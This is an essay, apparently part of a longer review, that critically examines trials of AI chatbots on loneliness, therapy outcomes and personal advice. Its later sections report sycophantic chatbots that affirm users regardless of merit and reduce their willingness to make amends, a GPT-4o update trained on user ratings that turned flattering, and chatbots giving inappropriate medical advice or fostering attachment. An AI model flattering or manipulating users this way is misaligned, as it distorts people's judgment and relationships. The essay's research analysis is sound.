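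The long break would look better than it was if the people who dropped out of the one-day group were mostly sociable, and worse if they were mostly lonely.

Zhao and colleagues adjusted for dropout in two ways. Their main model uses the answers participants gave to account for the missing ones, and a second analysis gives more weight to remaining participants who resemble those who left. Both methods work if dropping out depends on things the researchers measured, such as loneliness at the start, but they can't correct for someone who stopped answering because their social life improved after their last survey.

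Allcott and colleagues found a difference of only two percentage points between their groups' completion rates, but still calculated how much it could have biased their results. They removed people from the group with the higher completion rate until the rates matched, once removing those with the best results and once those with the worst. Quitting Facebook still showed a benefit in both cases.

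A rough version of this calculation for the AI trial removes about one in seven people from the two-week group. If final scores vary by about 0.7 SD among people who began equally lonely, the effect could be anywhere from a drop of 0.28 SD to a rise of 0.08 SD. Both extremes are unlikely because they would require everyone who left to be at the same end of the scale. But the uneven dropout could account for the whole effect, and I think it is the trial's most serious weakness.

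### Self-reports and unblocked phones

Participants knew how long their break was and reported their own loneliness. Those on the two-week break can also guess what the study is about from repeated questions about how many people they have met. The one-day control reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It is reassuring that mood and general well-being did not improve, because participants who wanted to please the researchers, or who expected the break to do them good, would presumably have said they felt happier too.

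In a follow-up survey two weeks after the break, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the control group, a difference of 0.43 SD. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or minutes. Participants may well have overstated how much they had changed, though the usage data cover only ChatGPT and are too imprecise to show that they did.

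In the Facebook study by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, participants' own reports similarly suggested that much of the time saved went to offline activities. In the later experiments, software on some participants' phones recorded which apps they used. These participants spent about three-quarters of the time saved from Facebook, and all of the time saved from Instagram, in other apps. Zhao's team had no comparable record of time spent with friends.

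The study didn't block AI assistants on phones, which probably made the effect look smaller. A participant who switched from ChatGPT to another company's app on a phone would have gone undetected unless they reported it. By a measure that combines account checks with self-reports, 81 percent of those who finished the two weeks kept to the break. The loneliness estimate is an intention-to-treat effect, which includes participants who didn't keep to the break, so a full break may have a slightly larger effect. The supplement gives a separate estimate that accounts for incomplete adherence.

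Everyone in the trial had agreed to stop using AI assistants for $40 a week. Because this was true of both groups, it doesn't bias the comparison, but it does limit who the result applies to. People who need AI most, such as developers who refuse to work without it, presumably stayed out, as did people too attached to a chatbot to give it up for $40 a week. A break might do those attached users much more good, or much more harm, than it did the participants.

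I think the break probably made these users slightly less lonely, but by less than 0.10 SD. The reported increase in contact with other people fits that conclusion, though it has the same weaknesses as the loneliness scores.

### Why stopping is not starting in reverse

Zhao says in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) that her team wanted to study sustained use because assistants were already common when they planned the trial. Adults who have never used a chatbot are increasingly unusual, and their reasons for avoiding AI may affect how they respond to it.

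A deactivation experiment directly tests what someone would want to know when deciding whether to take two weeks off from AI assistants, but it is less informative about how AI has affected people since they started using it.

A trial that asks people to give up ChatGPT for two weeks could find only a small benefit from stopping, even if they had lost a good deal by starting. Suppose a man used to ask two colleagues for help with spreadsheets but stopped when he got ChatGPT. A trial of the effects of starting would record the loss of those conversations within days. Three years later, one colleague has changed jobs and the other has fallen out of the habit of chatting with him. If he then gives up ChatGPT for two weeks, he may have only one awkward conversation as a result.

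A short break can also exaggerate the benefit. People who know they will get their assistant back can put off tedious tasks until then. Asking friends for help may be pleasant for two weeks but become a burden to everyone by the third month. And the novelty of a break may encourage people to put effort into their social lives that they wouldn't keep up.

Researchers have evidence on the effects of both starting and stopping Facebook use. Allcott and colleagues cite a study that found students' mental health worsened by 0.085 SD when Facebook arrived at American colleges in 2004 and 2005. People who gave it up in 2020 gained a similar amount, 0.060 SD. But the early Facebook had no news feed and the earlier study covered only students, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

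Both kinds of trial also change the behavior of individuals rather than whole groups. When a participant gives up ChatGPT, their friends and colleagues still have it, so they don't need to ask the participant anything. If a whole office stopped at once, coworkers would ask each other questions, and the effect on loneliness might be larger.

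## Therapy chatbots and the choice of comparison group

Many people who are depressed this month will feel somewhat better in two months, even without treatment. A trial of a therapy chatbot therefore needs a control group, and the result can depend on what that group gets instead. In some trials, the control group is put on a waiting list and gets the chatbot after the trial ends. In others, it gets books, a different chatbot or a human therapist.

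### Therabot and Rosie

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College that composes its own replies, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (*NEJM AI*, 2025). Its developers trained it on therapy conversations written by experts. The trial enrolled 210 adults with clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them had Therabot and got daily reminders to use it, and they then kept it for four more weeks without reminders. The other 104 waited eight weeks before getting Therabot, according to *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025).

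The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about how often people have had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27. After four weeks, scores had fallen by 6.13 points among Therabot users and 2.63 points among people on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the drops were 7.93 and 4.22 points. Therabot users also improved more on anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms.

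A larger and much longer trial in *JAMA Network Open* found no benefit from a different chatbot, Rosie. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the trial enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minorities across the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got access to Rosie and half got a children's book every month. After 12 months, the Rosie group scored 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher. On the GAD-7, a similar seven-question anxiety scale that runs from 0 to 21, the group scored 0.10 points higher, with an interval from 0.77 lower to 0.96 higher. Rosie also made no clear difference to sleep, emergency visits, postpartum checkups or contraception.

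| | Therabot | Rosie |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 210 adults with clinically significant symptoms | 400 pregnant women and new parents, most with few symptoms |
| Purpose of the chatbot | Therapy | Health information |
| Control group | Waiting list | A children's book every month |
| Length | Eight weeks | 12 months |
| PHQ-9 at the end, compared with the control group | Fell 3.7 points more | 0.2 points lower, not significant |

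### How many points a patient would notice

A common rule of thumb is that patients notice a change of about five points on the PHQ-9 or four on the GAD-7. A PHQ-9 score would fall by five points if five of the nine symptoms eased from "more than half the days" to "several days".

The five-point rule is about changes in one person, and it's easy to misapply to a trial. The average Therabot user improved by almost eight points, which a patient would notice, but people on the waiting list improved by more than four. The difference of 3.7 points is the best estimate of the average effect of having Therabot. Although this is less than five, some users may have improved by ten points because of Therabot while others did not benefit. The share of each group that improved by at least five points would be more informative.

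Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) leads with a 51 percent reduction in depressive symptoms, a figure for the Therabot group alone. If it corresponds to that group's 7.93-point drop, people started at about 15.5 points, and the waiting-list group's 4.22-point drop was a reduction of about 27 percent. Jacobson, the senior researcher, also compares the results to outpatient therapy, but the trial assigned nobody to a human therapist.

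### Why the two trials may disagree

Most of Rosie's users had little room to improve. Their median score at the start was 3 on the PHQ-9 depression scale and 2 on the GAD-7 anxiety scale, so at least half of them could not have improved by 3.7 points on the depression scale. Comparing proportional changes is fairer. Therabot users ended at about 7.6 points, a third lower than the waiting list's 11.3. If Rosie had also cut scores by a third, someone who would otherwise have scored 3 would have scored 2. That one-point benefit is just inside the confidence interval for Rosie's effect, so the trial can't rule out that Rosie was about as effective for its users as Therabot was.

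The trial is even less informative about participants who did have serious symptoms. At 12 months, moderate to severe depression was 1.28 times as common in the Rosie group as in the control group, but the interval runs from 0.70 to 2.36, so the result is consistent with anything from a substantial reduction in depression to a doubling.

Rosie also wasn't built to treat depression. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* (Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of the Spanish version, which answers questions using passages it finds in trusted health sources. The researchers hoped that better information would make mothers less uncertain and therefore less anxious, which is a much less direct route than therapy exercises.

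The control groups probably account for some of the gap too. People on a waiting list know they are missing out, and those who expect a chatbot in eight weeks may put off looking for other help. People who get the chatbot expect to improve, and they rate their own symptoms. All of this would make Therabot look more effective than it is. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active control group.

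The low starting scores seem to explain the null result better than the choice of control group does. Rosie's researchers suggest that the books and optional contact with staff may have helped the control group, which would have hidden some of Rosie's benefit, but a monthly board book is a weak treatment for depression. In the Spanish pilot, Norell and colleagues chose books partly to keep families in the study, and they note that the books took up less of people's attention than the chatbot.

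New mothers improved in a trial more like Therabot's. 2 Minute Medicine's *Mental health chatbot Woebot shown to help with postpartum depression and anxiety* describes 184 women who had given birth within the past six months and screened positive for symptoms. Those who were given Woebot for six weeks improved much more than those on a waiting list. This trial differed from Rosie's in its participants, chatbot and control group, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

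A benefit that faded within the year is a less convincing explanation, because Gallagher reports that analyses using the earlier surveys agreed with the 12-month result.

Dartmouth's staff read Therabot's conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. So few interventions probably explain little of the average improvement, but because staff supervised the chatbot, the trial doesn't show how safe it would be without them.

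Both chatbots are old. Dartmouth began developing Therabot in 2019, and the Spanish version of Rosie ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. So the age of the models doesn't explain why the results differ, though newer models might do better or worse.

More than 98 percent of the Rosie group asked at least one question, but participants earned 50 cents for each one, up to $45, so usage is a poor measure of Rosie's success. Those who used Rosie more slept longer but were also more anxious, perhaps because anxious parents have more questions.

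### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) used two comparison groups in one trial. For three weeks, 44 people had sessions with ChatMind, an app that guides users toward small practical steps, and 60 talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. Another 43 only filled in the questionnaires. They were in effect a waiting list, since everyone got ChatMind afterwards.

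| Comparison | Difference in PHQ-9 scores |
|---|---|
| ChatMind and questionnaires only | 0.47 SD lower with ChatMind |
| ChatGPT and questionnaires only | 0.44 SD lower with ChatGPT |
| ChatMind and ChatGPT | Almost none |

Kuta and colleagues could have reported that a specialized therapy chatbot relieves depression if they had made only the first comparison, or that it has no effect beyond that of a general chatbot if they had made only the third. Both statements fit the data, but the trial doesn't show whether talking to either chatbot helped or whether people felt better because they were doing something about their problems.

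The results are also imprecise because the groups had only 44 and 60 participants. The margin of error is about 0.39 SD before adjustment, so ChatMind could be noticeably better or worse than ChatGPT. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale. Only 39 percent of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62 percent of the ChatGPT group.

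A human therapist can also be a misleading comparison. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 995 distressed university students to an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, the AI group scored 2.17 points lower on the GAD-7, an anxiety scale, than the therapy group and 2.15 points lower than the waiting list. Students in group therapy ended up no less anxious than those on the waiting list, so the AI platform outperformed a therapy that didn't work for anxiety in this trial.

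That detail can also be read more favorably for the AI platform. If attention and the feeling of being treated were enough to lower GAD-7 scores, group therapy should have lowered them too. This argument is weaker if many students skipped their group sessions.

Researchers can test what one feature adds by giving both groups nearly the same product. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a two-week trial that compared a generative AI version of Woebot with the scripted version. Neither the 160 participants nor the researchers dealing with them were supposed to know who had which version. This blinding, which is impossible with a waiting list, removes most of the difference in expectations between the groups.

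### Flourish and Mindsurf

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as writing in a journal or paying someone a compliment. They assigned 486 students at three American colleges either to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list. They kept every student in their assigned group for the analysis, including those who hardly opened the app.

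By week six, students with Flourish reported 0.33 SD more positive feelings. They also showed slightly better trends in loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a broad measure of flourishing. The p-values for those trends were between 0.03 and 0.05, so none would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of outcomes tested. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

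Analyzing all students in their assigned groups doesn't make up for missing answers, and the statistics for week six suggest that only about 350 of the 486 students completed that survey. Cachia and colleagues also acknowledge that, because they used a waiting list for comparison, they can't rule out that students responded to the feeling of being supported. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish. De Freitas, whose experiments on companion chatbots measured relief around the time of a chat, advises the company and owns shares in it.

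The evidence from Mexico is stronger. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) studied 1,964 women with at least mild distress and offered some of them free access to Mindsurf, an app with a mood diary, audio exercises and a chatbot based on cognitive behavioral therapy. According to their summary, *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being*, access improved mental health by about 0.3 SD over six months. The share of women with moderate or worse depression was 12.6 percentage points lower than in the control group. For anxiety, the difference was 8.7 points.

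Women with the app were also 5 percentage points more likely to see a psychotherapist. Even if therapy had cured all of those extra patients, it would explain less than half of the reduction in depression. But the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the diary and the audio exercises, and women who knew they had been given an app may have rated their symptoms more favorably.

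In the first week, 82 percent of the women with access used Mindsurf, but after three months only 22 percent did. The benefits lasted despite this drop. Longer access increased use but did not make the women any better off, so a company could not have judged Mindsurf's benefits by counting returning users.

### Ash without a control group

Ash is a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults who used Ash and started with at least moderate depression or anxiety, but did not assign anyone to a control group. Within ten weeks, participants' depression scores fell by 0.93 SD and their anxiety scores by 0.79 SD.

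In the Therabot trial, the waiting-list group improved by 4.22 points in eight weeks without any chatbot. If the SD is about five points, that is more than 0.8 SD. Most of Ash's apparent effect could therefore be improvement that would have happened without it.

Some of that improvement is natural recovery, and some is a statistical effect called regression to the mean. People's scores go up and down, and a study that admits only people with high scores catches many of them at a bad moment. If the population average is μ and two scores from the same person have a correlation of r, someone who scores x now can be expected to score

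μ + r(x − μ)

next time. With an average of 5, a correlation of 0.7 and a first score of 15, the expected second score is 12. The person seems to have improved by three points with no treatment and no lasting change in their condition.

Norell and colleagues' Spanish pilot of Rosie shows the risk of judging a chatbot only by how much its users improve. Among the pilot's 30 participants, anxiety in the Rosie group fell by a statistically significant two points, but the groups did not differ significantly. In the trial with 400 people, the difference in anxiety between groups was a tenth of a point.

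A later study of Ash is larger but has the same problem. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed 1,284 new users for four weeks. Sleep, life satisfaction, relationships and the number of days people left home all improved by 0.14 to 0.26 SD.

The study included only users who answered both surveys, and people whom Ash didn't help had less reason to stay for the second. Half of the included users had Ash open for more than 39 hours in those four weeks, while Therabot users averaged about six hours over their trial. Everyone also joined between January and June, when many people leave home more often as the weather improves. A control group recruited in the same months would have accounted for both the weather and natural recovery.

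### Averages over many trials

Reviewers have combined the results of many chatbot trials, and their averages differ.

| Review | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* | 0.40 SD lower | 0.03 SD lower, not significant |
| *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* | 0.46 SD lower, with an interval that includes zero | Not pooled here |
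| An analysis of 18 trials listed in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* | 0.26 SD lower | 0.19 SD lower |

The control groups in those 18 trials included waiting lists, books, information and usual treatment. If a chatbot lowers depression by 0.5 SD compared with a waiting list and by 0.1 SD compared with a good self-help book, a review with equal numbers of both kinds of trial will report 0.3 SD. That overstates the benefit for someone choosing between the chatbot and the book, and understates it for someone whose alternative is nothing. If the next ten trials all use waiting lists, the average will rise even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

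Because the effect may vary between settings, the second review also estimates a range for a future trial, from a reduction of 1.50 SD to an increase of 0.58 SD. The range is so wide that the average is almost no help in predicting a particular chatbot's effect.

### Counting rare harms

A chatbot can help most users a little and still seriously harm a few, for instance by encouraging someone's delusions or responding badly to a suicidal message. Such harm is hard to detect from average scores.

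To their credit, Van Swearingen and colleagues checked whether a flattering chatbot might inflate people's view of themselves. They asked Ash users to rate, from 1 to 4, how far they agreed that they had special abilities that others lack. The average did not change. But if ten of the 1,284 users had gone from 1 to 4, the average would have risen by only 0.02 points, about the same as the study's standard error. A count of people whose answers rose sharply would be more useful than the average.

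Serious adverse events are harder to study because most trials are too small to include any. In the trial with 995 students, none of the 336 assigned to the AI platform had one. If the true risk is p, the chance of no events among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n, which is 0.9 percent here, so the result is compatible with serious harm to almost one user in a hundred. If the risk were one in a thousand, a thousand people would be harmed among a million users, but there would be a 71 percent chance of no cases in a group of 336.

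A suicide attempt or hospital admission during a trial doesn't show that the chatbot caused it, because these things also happen to some distressed people who don't use one. Researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a chatbot raises a risk from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. None of the therapy trials here is nearly that large, so researchers would have to combine many trials, which only works if they all define and record harms in the same way.

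Researchers should decide before the trial which events count, such as suicide attempts, psychotic episodes and hospital admissions, and look for them equally hard in both groups. Therabot's 15 safety interventions don't meet that standard, because staff found those crises by reading chatbot messages, which the waiting-list group didn't send. Researchers also need to trace participants who drop out, since someone in hospital is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire. They should also report how many people in each group got much worse.

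The choice of questionnaire matters too. Angelucci, Fabregas and Vazquez (2025), in *Digital Mental Health*, registered the PHQ-8 as the depression measure for their study in Mexico. The PHQ-8 leaves out the ninth question of the PHQ-9, which asks about thoughts of death and self-harm.

Differences in self-reported harms can be hard to interpret. Among participants who were pregnant when they joined the Rosie trial, the chatbot group reported 1.4 times as many pregnancy complications as the control group. People may have learned from Rosie to recognize symptoms that others overlooked, or the difference may be due to chance. A review of medical records by someone who doesn't know which group each person was in would help distinguish better reporting from real harm.

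Human monitoring also makes a chatbot's safety harder to judge, because staff who step in may prevent the harm that the trial is supposed to count. Stepping in is right for the participants, but a low number of serious events then doesn't show that the chatbot would be safe without monitoring. Researchers can partly solve this by reporting each intervention as a possible harm averted. In Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), the Therabot researchers warn that generative AI without a clinician's oversight can become dangerous to someone in a mental-health crisis.

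## Personal advice from chatbots that flatter

People who would never look for a therapy app may still ask ChatGPT whether to end a friendship or leave a job. One danger is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm what users say or believe regardless of merit. Researchers can test the effects of sycophancy by randomly assigning people to chatbots that flatter to different degrees. Participants don't know which version they have, as in the trial that compared two versions of Woebot.

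*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations. The largest was a three-week trial with a sample that matched the US population on age, gender and ethnicity.

### Three versions of one chatbot

Every chatbot in these studies ran on the same version of GPT-4o, with the same instructions about tone and format. The researchers told the flattering version to agree with users and support their views. The neutral version was harder to make because language models tend to agree with users by default. The researchers had GPT-4o write a reply without instructions to take sides, then used a second request to remove validating phrases. For a third, challenging version, they added a hidden earlier exchange in which the user seemed to ask the chatbot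 to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning.

Suppose a user has stopped answering messages from a friend she finds draining. The flattering version might praise her for protecting her energy. The neutral version might describe how the friend could see the silence and what the user stands to gain or lose. The challenging version might ask why she hasn't told the friend anything.

The researchers tested the versions before the studies and had an AI model grade a sample of the real conversations. Participants also rated how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them. All three checks showed that the versions behaved as intended.

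### Three weeks of conversations

The trial's 1,364 participants got one of the three versions or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns, each on a topic they picked from a list of 16. The researchers wrote the topics around possibly unwise actions, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, because uncritical agreement is most likely to do harm in such cases. The chatbots kept no memory from one conversation to the next.

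The four main outcomes were how well participants felt other people understood them, their intellectual humility, their tendency to rate themselves above others, and whether they would rather take a personal problem to the chatbot or to someone close to them. The researchers also asked how much time participants spent with other people and how satisfied they were with those interactions.

By the end, users of the flattering version were nearly as willing to seek advice from it as from close friends and family.

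| Outcome | Flattering version compared with the neutral one |
|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot as advisers | 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) |
| Satisfaction with real social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (0.20 SD lower) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
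| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | Higher |
| Helpfulness of the conversations, and mood after them | Higher |

The drop in satisfaction is as large as if one user in five had marked an answer one point lower. With about 340 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.15 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Satisfaction was a preregistered but exploratory outcome, so a chance finding is more likely than for a main outcome. About 16 percent of chatbot users dropped out, but the rate did not differ significantly between the three versions.

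The comparison with the neutral version also doesn't show whether flattery made people less satisfied with their friends or the neutral version made them more satisfied.

Ibrahim and colleagues think that flattering chatbots make friends seem worse by comparison. People who used a neutral chatbot felt that other people understood them better than the chatbot did, by 0.56 points. Among those who used a flattering one, the gap was 0.13 points. In a separate study, 592 people discussed a problem with one of these two versions and then imagined taking the same problem to a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the flattering version expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (0.26 SD).

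### The version a product team would pick

In the last of the five studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each version, labeled A, B and C, and said which one they most wanted to continue with. The flattering version was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

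A product team that chose between the two versions by user ratings would therefore ship the one with the worse social outcome. The team would have had to ask about users' friends to notice the problem. Even three weeks of ratings wouldn't have revealed it, because users of the flattering version kept rating their conversations as more helpful throughout the trial.

Something similar happened with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI launched and withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, then looked at the same kind of ratings in its A/B test. Because the model had been trained to get good ratings, it also got them in the test, which made the test a poor check on the training. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has since committed to blocking launches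 over a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good.

Users don't always want more flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an objective version of a chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly flattering one 4.47, but they did not rate the flattering one significantly above the default version. They exchanged about as many messages with every version, so message counts would not have revealed the difference in ratings.

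### Is feeling understood the benefit?

Defenders of the flattering chatbot could accept all these results and draw the opposite conclusion. People want to feel understood, and someone with nobody to call at midnight may value that more than balanced advice. The flattering version did not reduce the time people spent with others. Users may have thought slightly less of their conversations with other people only because they now had something better to compare them with. If so, the product team gave people what they wanted, with only a small downside.

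This defense fits less well with what people said in advance that they wanted. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people how important different kinds of support would be when they discussed a personal problem. Half rated support from a chatbot and half rated support from someone close. Those rating someone close gave much more importance to emotional support (0.77 SD) and recognition of their strengths (0.64 SD), but the two groups rated practical advice and new perspectives about equally. When 391 other people tried the chatbots, the flattering version gave them more emotional support and recognition than the neutral one, but no more practical help. Still, people may not know how much they would like a sympathetic chatbot until they try one.

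Researchers could decide between the two readings by giving each person both versions for several weeks in random order, explaining how each was made and how it affected the average user's social life, and then asking which one they want to keep. If most people still chose flattery, it would be hard to argue that they were being fooled. In a longer trial, researchers could also ask participants' friends whether the friendship had suffered, and ask participants months later whether they regretted their decisions. If friendships had not suffered and regrets were no more common with the flattering version, the dip in satisfaction would look harmless.

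In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers told some participants that their chatbot was sycophantic and might affect their relationships and well-being. These participants saw the chatbot differently and depended on it less, which suggests that flattery appeals to people partly because they don't notice it. But the warning didn't reduce the chatbot's influence on their judgment, so informing people may not be enough to protect them.

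### Apologizing after a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. Cheng and Lee also worked on Ibrahim's studies, so the two sets of results don't come from independent teams.

In the most realistic experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people recall a fairly minor conflict from their own lives, in which it was unclear who was right, and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a version that took their side about as often as commercial chatbots do, and half got one that disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people with the flattering version ended up 1.03 points more convinced that they were in the right than the other group, and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair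 the relationship. But they rated its replies 9 percent higher and said they were more likely to use it again. Participants often called flattering chatbots "objective" or "fair".

Another 1,605 people read a single reply about an imagined conflict, and flattery reduced their willingness to make amends by more than a full point. Users of an online forum had judged the person in these imagined conflicts to be in the wrong, so flattery moved participants away from the view of outsiders. Forum users had not judged the real conflicts, so some participants whom the disapproving chatbot persuaded to apologize may not have been in the wrong.

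The live experiment also doesn't show how much of the difference comes from flattery. Average willingness to repair the conflict was about 4.9 with the disapproving version and 4.4 with the flattering one. Without a score for people who talked to no chatbot, we can't tell whether flattery made people less conciliatory, disapproval made them more so, or both. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, explaining that people often took neutral replies as approval.

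Ibrahim's team compared flattery with neutrality in an additional study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the flattering version did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral version did, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologize, but this result suggests that disapproval explains a good part of what Cheng and colleagues found.

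*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included the missing group without a chatbot. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to talk to an ordinary chatbot, talk to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or go straight to the decision.

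The ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a user's leaning than against it, but people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent had expected the chatbot to move people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users discount the flattery they expect and still learn something from the rest of what the chatbot says. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate.

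The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it left them no further apart than having no chatbot did. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable. So flattery doesn't always distort decisions, and a company that keeps adding it may lose users. But people probably have less emotionally at stake in an investment puzzle than in a quarrel with a sister, and they may be worse at discounting praise when they badly want to be right.

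### Following advice without feeling better

Bad advice can do harm only if people act on it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* that most people say they follow a chatbot's personal advice. In their trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, 2,302 people representative of the UK population talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups, which differed in the instructions given to GPT-4o, discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. A ninth, the control group, talked about hobbies.

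Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those in the eight advice groups said they had followed the advice. GPT-4o also made suggestions about hobbies, and 59.5 percent of the hobby group said they had followed them. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62 percent reported following the advice.

The advice did not make people feel better than the chat about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 points lower on a well-being measure that combined ten questionnaires. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 points, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but the same was true in the hobby group. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated to change their lives.

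This doesn't show that the advice was bad. Good career advice might take years to improve someone's life, and a 20-minute conversation would rarely change anyone's general well-being. Participants also reported their own behavior, and someone who went to bed early twice might count that as following advice to sleep more. But a company that counted how often users acted on its chatbot's advice would be measuring the chatbot's influence, which was high in this trial, and could learn little about whether the advice helped.

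The trial also provides limited evidence about safety, because a second AI model screened every reply and replaced harmful ones. Without this filter, about one in a hundred participants would have received a potentially harmful message.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday. At the friendly end of the range, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user as a friend would, while at the other end it was cold and formal.

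The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that represents relationship-seeking inside the model. If h is the model's internal activity at some point while it writes, they replaced it with

h + λv,

where v is the steering vector and λ (lambda) sets the strength. They used five values of λ, from −1 for the coldest version to +1 for the friendliest, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. Users can sometimes talk a chatbot out of written instructions, but they can't easily undo a change to its internal activity.

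After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was about 4 points. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. At those rates, the gap would disappear after about 31 sessions, or a little over six weeks, though nobody has checked whether the trend continues. A team that tested only first impressions would have greatly overestimated how much users would like the friendly versions a month later.

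People nevertheless became more attached to the friendly versions. They felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. Their emotional health was no different from that of people with the cold versions (the confidence interval was only 0.05 SD either way). Their social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, did not differ significantly either. Kirk and colleagues compare this to how people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

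Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that attachment often outlasts the early excitement in good friendships too. They are concerned because people felt less understood as the weeks went by. But Ibrahim's participants felt slightly more understood over three weeks, even with the neutral version. The two trials used different models, and half of Kirk's participants had to discuss politics, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

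Repeated use may affect how people see a chatbot as much as the chatbot's manner does. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for five days and varied how much information it had about them. Repeated use affected how close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful and competent they found it, more than personalization did. A developer who saw these ratings rise after adding a feature could easily credit the feature for an effect of repeated use.

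Kirk and colleagues also assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or politics with a chatbot. After a month, those who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 SD. Both groups used a chatbot, so the difference must come from the topic. Dwelling on one's own life may lower mood a little, or arguing about public policy may raise it. Fréget's French trial, in which daily personal conversations with AI left people lonelier, could not separate the effect of AI from that of daily introspection.

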